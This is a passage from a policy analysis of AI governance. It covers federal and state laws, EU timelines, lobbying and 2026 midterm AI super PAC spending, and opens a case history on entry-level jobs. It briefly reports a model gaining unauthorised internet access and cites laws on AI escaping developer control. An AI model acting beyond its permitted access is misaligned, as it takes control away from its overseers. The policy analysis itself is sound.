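Part of the explanation is that Congress has a regular opportunity to legislate on military matters. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual defense policy laws. AGORA can also list sections of one act as separate documents, so a single defense act may add many to the count. A senator worried about AI-assisted weapons can attach a section to a bill that is almost certain to pass, but there is no such bill for a senator worried about concentrated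 power.

Hung and colleagues suggest that questions of distribution are also harder to agree on. Almost everybody wants to keep nerve gas away from terrorists, but people disagree about when a company has become too powerful and what to do about it. Officials may also be slow to restrict a concentration of power that would benefit their own government.

Government documents don't have to cover harms in proportion to their severity. One well-enforced competition law could limit concentrated power more than a hundred documents that mention it. The comparison is good evidence that concentrated power gets little attention in federal AI policy, but weaker evidence that people have little protection from it.

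### Finance and health care

The classifier also scored documents on 14 sectors of the economy. National security appears in 415 documents (61%) and public administration in 392 (57%), compared with 170 (25%) for health care and 93 (14%) for finance. The experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but gave public administration a median rating above 4 out of 5 for only three.

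To compare the two, Hung and colleagues convert each vulnerability rating v, which runs from 1 to 5, to a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtract the sector's share of the documents that mention the risk:

divergence = (v − 1)/4 − share

Finance has a rating of 5 for fraud and appears in 20% of the documents that mention fraud, so its divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Hung and colleagues combine each sector's 24 divergences by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps. Finance has the highest score. In a second version that also takes depth into account, finance and health care have the two highest scores.

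The scores are useful only for ranking sectors. Finance would score zero on fraud only if every document that mentions fraud also mentioned finance, including one about fake applications for student grants. Hung and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as the size of a gap in regulation.

Even the ranking may mislead, because banks and hospitals already face strict general rules, which AGORA mostly leaves out. A bank must manage its lending risks whether a person or a program approves the loans, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices that contain software. These rules may not be enough for AI, because a bank examiner can ask a loan officer why she rejected an applicant but may get no useful answer from a model. The scores identify sectors worth checking, and a check might find that the existing rules work.

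### General law, dead bills and the classifier

General law fills some gaps better than others. Unemployment insurance pays an accountant who loses her job to software, just as it would if her firm had moved abroad. But in most states it stops after about six months, and it pays nothing to a graduate whom no firm will hire, because he has no earnings to base a claim on. Election law applies to a candidate who lies in a video about where to vote, whether or not the video is synthetic, but it covers much less of the ordinary deception that AI makes easier.

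The gap on concentrated power is harder to dismiss. US competition law can stop one AI company from buying another, but it does not forbid a company from dominating a market by making a better product. Nor does it cover a president who replaces officials with AI systems that never refuse an order. Constitutional limits would apply to some of that president's actions, but those limits have always relied partly on officials' willingness to refuse orders, and replacing the officials would remove that check.

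The count also mixes laws with proposals. Across AGORA's wider collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that only 43% of the documents written as binding law had been enacted. Another 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. A defunct bill is evidence of its sponsor's concern, but it doesn't protect anyone. If the same rates applied to the 21 documents on power centralization, only about nine would be in force.

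The count also gives every document equal weight, so an executive order that directs the whole government counts as much as a section of a flood-forecasting act that lists AI as a possible research topic. It combines six years into a single total, which can't show whether attention to a harm is growing. Many of the documents date from before ChatGPT, when few legislators thought about AI.

The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude. If only 3% of documents mention power centralization, six typical documents would contain an average of 0.2 that do, so the pilot could hardly have tested Claude on power centralization, the count that matters most here.

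The MIT AI Risk Initiative has found that the model tends to overstate how well documents cover a risk when they use the language of governance. An early version of its *AI Governance Map* warned that the results for governance failure were unusable for this reason. This bias would make the true figure for power centralization lower than 21. But the model could also have missed documents that describe concentrated power in unusual terms. One person could settle most of the doubt in a few days by reading the 21 documents and a random sample of the other 663.

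### Other countries

The MIT mapping project classifies about 1,000 documents from the same archive, including some from other countries. The risks with the most coverage are again attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The risks with the least are AI welfare, interactions between AI systems, devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

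About two thirds of the documents are the same US federal ones, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says most of its material comes from the United States and that it is trying to add more from elsewhere. For now, its overall ranking can't show whether other governments neglect the same harms.

A smaller comparison covers more kinds of policy. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scores 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on their coverage of 29 risks. A score of 0 means no mention, 1 a mention, 2 specific provisions and 3 provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64. Economic risks score lowest, at 0.30, and the alignment and control of AI systems scores highest, at 1.04. Only 2% of the scores are 3s, almost all of them for EU laws.

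The low score for economic harms agrees with the federal count, but the high score for control does not, since few federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. The difference probably arises because the post chose policies partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which favors documents about controlling it.

Company policies in the post show an even sharper contrast. Anthropic's policy on severe risks scores 2.3 on alignment and control, well above the EU AI Act's 1.3, but only 0.3 on economic risks, where Google DeepMind's scores zero. This fits the prediction that developers put the least effort into economic harms, though these policies are meant for catastrophes and a company could address jobs elsewhere. The post also recommends new rules where scores are lowest because they would bring the highest marginal return. This doesn't follow from the scores, which show where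 rules are missing but not which rules would help.

Governments' policies also differ in legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Britain relies on its existing regulators. South Korea has a comprehensive statute that also promotes the industry.

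A count of documents would treat all these as equivalent. It would also miss a shift reported in Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU, China and India and finds all four moving toward lighter regulation while building up their capacity to regulate.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The names of four international summits suggest a similar change. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit followed in 2024. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in 2025, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

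The Bletchley Declaration focused on the most capable AI models. It warned that they might cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. These are mostly security harms, though the declaration also mentioned bias and privacy.

At the Seoul summit, governments named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. But sixteen companies also made the most specific safety promise of the four summits there, agreeing to publish their plans for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would stop developing a model.

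The change was clearest in Paris. The summit's statement emphasized access to AI, sustainability and international cooperation, and gave much less space to catastrophe. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. As Prabhakar and colleagues note, neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. India then organized the New Delhi summit around seven themes. One was safe and trusted AI, and the others included science, skills, economic development and wider access to computing power.

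Between Bletchley and Paris, the emphasis moved from safety to opportunity, but it also moved from one set of harms to another. The Paris statement called for avoiding market concentration and for AI that would be good for workers, two subjects that US federal documents barely address. A trade unionist might therefore see Paris as an improvement on Bletchley, while someone who fears engineered pandemics would see it as a retreat.

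None of the declarations is binding, so governments can add a sentence about jobs while committing to almost nothing. The Seoul promises have probably had more effect than anything in the declarations, because California later wrote a similar duty to publish safety plans into law.

### State laws on catastrophe and chatbots

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI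 that escapes its developer's control. The law therefore addresses security harms but not job losses, however large.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the bill had the support of AVERI, an organization that wants outside auditors to have secure access to AI companies' non-public information. Such access is becoming a legal obligation. Both laws mainly address security harms.

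States have also acted on social harms. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in about two dozen states early in the year. At least eight states, including California, Idaho and Utah, had already enacted chatbot measures. Common requirements include telling users they are talking to a machine and responding safely when someone mentions self-harm. In one monthly update, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that 13 states had enacted or substantially changed AI laws, on subjects including companion chatbots, deepfakes and the use of AI in health insurance.

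A count of federal documents leaves out the work of state legislators, who have acted on dependence on chatbots even though few researchers have studied it. Because there is so little research, nobody can say with much confidence that reminding users that they are talking to a machine makes them less dependent on it.

### The dispute over federal override

The technology industry has long complained about having to follow different rules in different states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The task force doesn't address any of the four kinds of harm, and if it wins its cases, people could lose protection against several of them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works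 on security harms by testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Members of Congress have since tried to combine an override of state AI laws with federal safety rules. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens of bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. The most detailed proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

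Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

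Senators from both parties discussed a stronger version in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could also block the release of unsafe models and that federal law would again override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

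Democrats then offered two plans of their own on the same day in October. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help people who can trace a loss to a particular chatbot more than they would help workers whose wages fall because many employers have adopted AI.

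At least one federal bill deals with economic harms. In late 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. This would measure the harm without reducing it, but better data would help anyone deciding how much support workers need.

### Europe's new timetable

The EU AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring and some forms of manipulation since February 2025. These bans mostly concern political and social harms. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation, and those whose models pose systemic risks have had extra duties that mainly address security harms.

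The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, so they address mainly social harms and some economic ones. They require developers to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. The European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would need weren't ready.

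Talks between member states and the European Parliament on postponing the rules failed in late April after 12 hours, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). The proposal would have delayed the rules to December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7 that moved the main deadline to December 2027, according to *AI Governance Handbook* (2026). The EU then revised the schedule in Regulation 2026/1744.

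The delay therefore mainly affects protections against social harms, while the duties for the most powerful models stay in place. If a program unfairly rejects a job applicant, she can still use Europe's discrimination and data protection laws, but she may have to prove what happened inside a system that its developer didn't yet have to document.

### The harms that new policy addresses

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main kind of harm |
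|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Security |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Security |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Security |
| State chatbot laws | Law in at least eight states | Social |
| EU bans on certain practices | In force | Political and social |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force | Security |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Main deadline now December 2027 | Social, some economic |
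| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Draft | Security |
| Senate duty of care | Talks stalled in September | Security |
| House draft on lawsuits | Draft | Any harm that victims can trace to a developer |
| Hawley–Warner bill on layoffs | Proposal | Economic |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Active | Security |
| Justice Department task force | Active | None |

None of the measures in the table deals mainly with concentrated power, although the EU's bans and the audits in some US measures might limit a few abuses of it. This is consistent with the federal document count, which omits most of these measures because they are too recent or too local. Together, the table and the count are therefore better evidence that legislators neglect this harm than the count of 21 documents alone.

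The claim that AI's harms are neglected is weaker for security and social harms, since legislators in several places have acted on both against the wishes of much of the industry. But a federal law overriding state AI laws could add protection against one harm while removing protection against another. If Congress created a strong duty of care for catastrophic risks and barred all state AI laws in return, people would be safer from engineered pandemics but would lose the state chatbot laws. The narrower House wording might spare laws about how people use chatbots while blocking SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which concern how companies develop models. Legislators can therefore let protection against one harm crowd out protection against another, even if they and voters remain equally worried about every harm.

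## Election and lobbying records

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on political influence, as one would expect if AI's harms were neglected. Businesses account for about four fifths of the lobbying on AI in Washington. In the 2026 midterm elections, however, groups that wanted more AI regulation spent about as much as the main group that wanted less, and voters opposed data centers in nearly every ballot measure about them. Much of the money for regulation came from Anthropic, AI employees and anonymous donors, so it may have gone toward addressing the harms those donors fear most.

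### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbyists in Washington must report every quarter who pays them, how much they receive and which subjects they raise, but they don't have to divide the money between subjects. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company. Meta's planned 2026 spending on buildings and equipment averages that much every 22 minutes. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the lobbying money concerned AI and how much concerned taxes or social media.

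The figures are easier to interpret for companies that mainly sell AI. In 2025 OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

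Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). At that rate they would spend $80 million a year, about a seventh of what philanthropists gave for AI safety in 2025. But most of the philanthropic money pays for research and training, and US tax law limits how much charities can lobby.

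Counting lobbyists gives a better comparison between companies and civil society. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. They work for Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence. They found that 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The number of organizations lobbying on them rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 over the same period.

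Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63.

The 82% counts corporate lobbyists whether or not they oppose regulation. The biggest clients include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association, and a film company may want stricter rules on what AI developers can copy. Anthropic's lobbyists count as corporate even when they ask for safety rules, while a university's lobbyists may only want research grants. Someone who mentioned AI once in a year also counts the same as someone who worked on nothing else.

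The search probably missed some lobbying too. A company that wants power for a data center might report only that it discussed "energy infrastructure". It might also send consultants to the technical meetings where regulators and electricity companies set the rules for the power grid, and lobbying reports don't cover those meetings.

### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU's transparency register asks organizations to declare their yearly lobbying budgets. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used it to estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). The industry now has the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.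 These figures cover digital policy in general, so AI's share is unknown.

American companies also meet often with EU policymakers. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) describes a Financial Times analysis of these meetings since the 2024 European election. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company.

The spending figures come from watchdogs that campaign against corporate lobbying, but they are based on what companies declare about themselves. If anything, companies probably declare too little, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) suggests. The figures cover only industry, so they don't allow a European comparison with civil society like the American one.

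Evidence that this lobbying works is weaker than evidence that it happens. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* describes an analysis that found that the European Commission's plan to loosen EU digital rules contains the industry's arguments. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, describes a massive campaign to weaken data protection, but adds that Germany and Ireland support it. Governments that want investment may have reached the same view as the companies without much persuasion.

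### Gaps in the election records

Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. They have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Many nonprofit advocacy groups don't have to, even if they give money to a super PAC. For example, a billionaire could give $10 million to such a nonprofit, which could then give $6 million to a super PAC and spend $4 million on advertisements praising data centers. The FEC's records would list the nonprofit, but not the billionaire, as the source of the $6 million, and might not show the other $4 million.

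The two main AI networks both include nonprofits of this kind. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, has Build American AI, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has Public First Action. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI as a "dark money" organization.

Leading the Future's super PACs have reported raising $80.8 million, according to the *Leading the Future* page of Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Four people gave 93% of it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them.

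Public First's money is harder to trace. By the end of September, its Democratic arm had raised $20.7 million and its Republican arm $8.4 million, according to *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages from the news site Transformer's campaign finance tracker. About 80% of the combined total, $23.3 million, came directly from Public First Action.

The records don't show whether Public First is Anthropic's network, as people often describe it. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had therefore supplied a quarter of the total. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending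 Anthropic's money on elections. If the nonprofit has obeyed, other donors paid for most of Public First's election spending, and the public doesn't know who they are. Anthropic's gifts could still have helped by paying for other work, which would free those donors' money for campaigns.

Newly formed companies can also hide where a super PAC's money goes. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, complained to the FEC about two of Leading the Future's super PACs. According to the group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), which reports allegations rather than findings, each paid virtually all its money to a single company formed shortly after the super PAC itself. Such an arrangement hides the final recipients, such as advertising firms and consultants, but not the donors.

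Even complete records would be little help to a voter watching a political ad on television. The Texas Tribune (2026) points out that names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC don't reveal a connection to AI. FEC records also leave out state elections, where AI money had exceeded $20 million by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### Why the totals differ

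Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Much of this must have been pledges, because the largest donors' reported gifts that month totaled $25 million. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), far more than the $80.8 million its super PACs have reported since. The rest could be money held by the nonprofit or pledges that donors later broke.

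Spending totals vary because sources count different committees over different periods. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted only the two biggest networks. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted 17 committees and reached a higher total at an earlier date. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) used a post-election total for House and Senate seats from White's tracker. White's election-night figure in *Election results* was about three times as large because it included committees funded by the cryptocurrency industry.

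| Count | Period | What it includes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tech Oversight Project | To June 12 | 17 committees | $54 million |
| CNBC | To the end of June | Two biggest networks, 40 candidates | $44 million |
| Sledge | Primaries | Two biggest networks | $50.7 million |
| Stan | Whole election cycle | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Tech Influence Watch and Transformer | To early December | Two biggest networks | $64 million |
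| White | To election night | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | $246 million |

The best single figure for AI super PAC spending in congressional races is $79 million. The two big networks account for about $64 million, so smaller committees probably spent most of the remaining $15 million. One smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by technology workers and wants more regulation.

Some totals also combine money from opposing sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors have given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. That total includes Anthropic's gifts to a group that wants more regulation, so it overstates what the industry has spent on avoiding regulation. It better measures how much political money comes from people with a financial stake in AI.

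### New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, and the candidate it attacked lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money on his side. The group could claim this as a victory, but the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin note that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending therefore failed if its aim was to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

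It may also have wanted to frighten other politicians. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he began donating because he feared such spending would stop candidates from speaking about AI. Election results can't show whether the spending had this effect, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. A better test would compare how often legislators sponsored AI bills before and after August 2025, and check whether those facing difficult primaries became more cautious than the rest.

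The threat looks weaker in hindsight. Almost all the $8.2 million that Leading the Future has spent opposing candidates went on Bores, so it spent little against other supporters of regulation. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) suggests that the primaries may also have made AI a more visible issue for voters, which would help supporters of regulation.

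Public First also did poorly. Its Democratic arm spent about four fifths of its money on a candidate who lost to another supporter of AI safety. If the only goal was for the district to elect a supporter of regulation, most of the $15 million probably achieved nothing.

### South Carolina and the general election

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline."

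Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races that Stan cites. One network supports regulation and the other opposes it, so the losses suggest that party mattered more than AI money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. That anger may have helped, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway.

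The networks mostly avoided such contests. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, since South Carolina alone accounts for 6% of the $79 million. Sledge attributes the caution to the industry's unpopularity. Another reason to prefer primaries in safe seats is that few people vote in them and the winner usually goes to Congress.

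A high success rate in safe seats is poor evidence of influence. In White's count, which includes cryptocurrency money, super PACs achieved their goal in 80 of 88 primaries, but much of that money may have gone to candidates who were going to win anyway. A donor can still gain from backing a certain winner, who may be more willing to take the donor's calls later, but election records would not show that benefit.

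Several donors seem to have concluded the money was wasted. Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, an investor who helped launch the network, regretted giving to it, according to his colleague Jay Carney. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

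Voters were more decisive when they could vote on AI infrastructure directly, siding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the midterms. This fits the economic model, since a data center's neighbors know which company to blame if their water runs short. The measures are good evidence that people can resist a visible, local harm without a large donor, but they aren't evidence that less visible harms will get the same attention.

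### Which harms the money raised

The campaign advertisements seldom explained AI's harms. NBC News reports that Leading the Future's advertisements for two Illinois Democrats praised their votes for the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law. One of Public First's advertisements for Bores said that "right-wing billionaires" who supported immigration raids were trying to buy the seat. This comes close to warning about concentrated power, but the advertisement proposed no remedy. Viewers also would not have learned from it that an AI company had funded the network behind it.

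The networks' policy positions are more informative than their advertisements. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. Public First wants more safety, transparency and oversight, and Anthropic said it was supporting a group that opposed freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. The state safety laws at issue mainly address security harms, as the table of recent measures showed. Neither network was founded to protect workers or to limit the power of AI companies, although the name of Public First's Democratic arm includes the word "jobs".

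Tech Influence Watch's *Public First* notes that critics think Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business. This is plausible, because a duty to publish safety plans adds little work for a company that already writes them. That motive wouldn't make the rules bad, since the public benefits from a security law that prevents a pandemic whatever its supporters' motives. The motive matters more for the policies Anthropic leaves out of its political spending, because a company has little reason to fund a campaign for higher taxes on AI profits or for breaking up AI companies.

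AI employees are a different case, because greed is a poor explanation for their donations. Anthropic's staff, including its chief executive, have given Public First's super PACs at least $3.2 million under their own names. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Google and OpenAI gave too. Many of these donors presumably own shares that strict regulation could make less valuable, and those at OpenAI opposed their own company's president. But even if they are entirely sincere, people who build AI systems may worry more about losing control of them than about a clerk losing her job, and their donations would reflect that.

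By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the midterms, according to Curi, while Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about the midterms when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The comparison leaves out the state-level money from Meta and Google, and the $42 million that AI industry sources gave to Donald Trump, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries*. That $42 million is more than Leading the Future spent on all its congressional races.

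### Lobbying between elections

Steinhauser's remark is more accurate for lobbying. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. That is more than AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole election cycle. The figure excludes spending on in-house lobbyists, but some of the contracts it counts probably also covered other subjects.

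Voters are also less likely to notice lobbying than an AI company's support for a candidate. They can react against that support, as they may have done in South Carolina, but very few will read a 269-page draft bill to find out who asked for an exemption. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current session. A company with 50 lobbyists can follow all of them, while a union with two would have to choose which to follow.

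In 2024 lobbyists and lawmakers told ABC News that the AI industry's lobbying campaign had succeeded, because Congress had made no progress on regulating AI (*The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). But lobbyists have a reason to take credit, and Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects. Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan echoed lobbyists' arguments and avoided the technology's safety and environmental problems. As in Brussels, officials may have already agreed with the lobbyists.

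The industry has also lost some important fights, including the Senate fight over a ban on enforcing state AI laws and the fights over safety laws in California and New York. These cases suggest that both the industry's lobbyists and their opponents find it easier to stop a law than to pass one. But a stalemate in Congress suits companies more than their opponents, because it leaves people in most states with only general law to protect them.

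Lobbying may therefore be a better use of money than elections for donors who want to reduce AI's harms, especially economic harms and concentrated power, which neither network was founded to address. If a lobbyist costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would pay for 50 lobbyists for a year, about as many as the 48 Amazon had working at least partly on AI in 2025.

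## Four case histories of harm and response

People have responded to AI's harms at very different speeds. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in September 2026 after a model gained access to the internet, and chatbot companies changed their products after bereaved parents sued them. Young people who can't find a first job in occupations exposed to AI have had much less help, although economists reported the problem in August 2025. These cases fit the prediction that a harm gets more attention when it has an identifiable victim and a company to blame. Campaign ads made with AI and a growing backlog of software flaws fit that prediction less well.

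### Entry-level jobs

The best evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, first used its records in 2025. Their updated study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

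Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

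The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. The 2025 study's headline figure of 13% came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew about 4%, so this is not mass unemployment. Employers are hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but they are not dismissing more of them. That makes the harm hard to see, because an applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether the firm bought software, moved the job abroad or preferred somebody else.

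The best reason to suspect that AI has reduced jobs for young people comes from data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but held steady or grew where users mostly get its help with their own work. The link between automation and falling employment weakens with workers' age.

Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) make one of the main objections in their title, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed rose about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took exposed occupations well below their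 earlier position. If employers had only been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped by late 2022.

Education is a more serious problem for the study, as a comparison of the most and least exposed occupations shows.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
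| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

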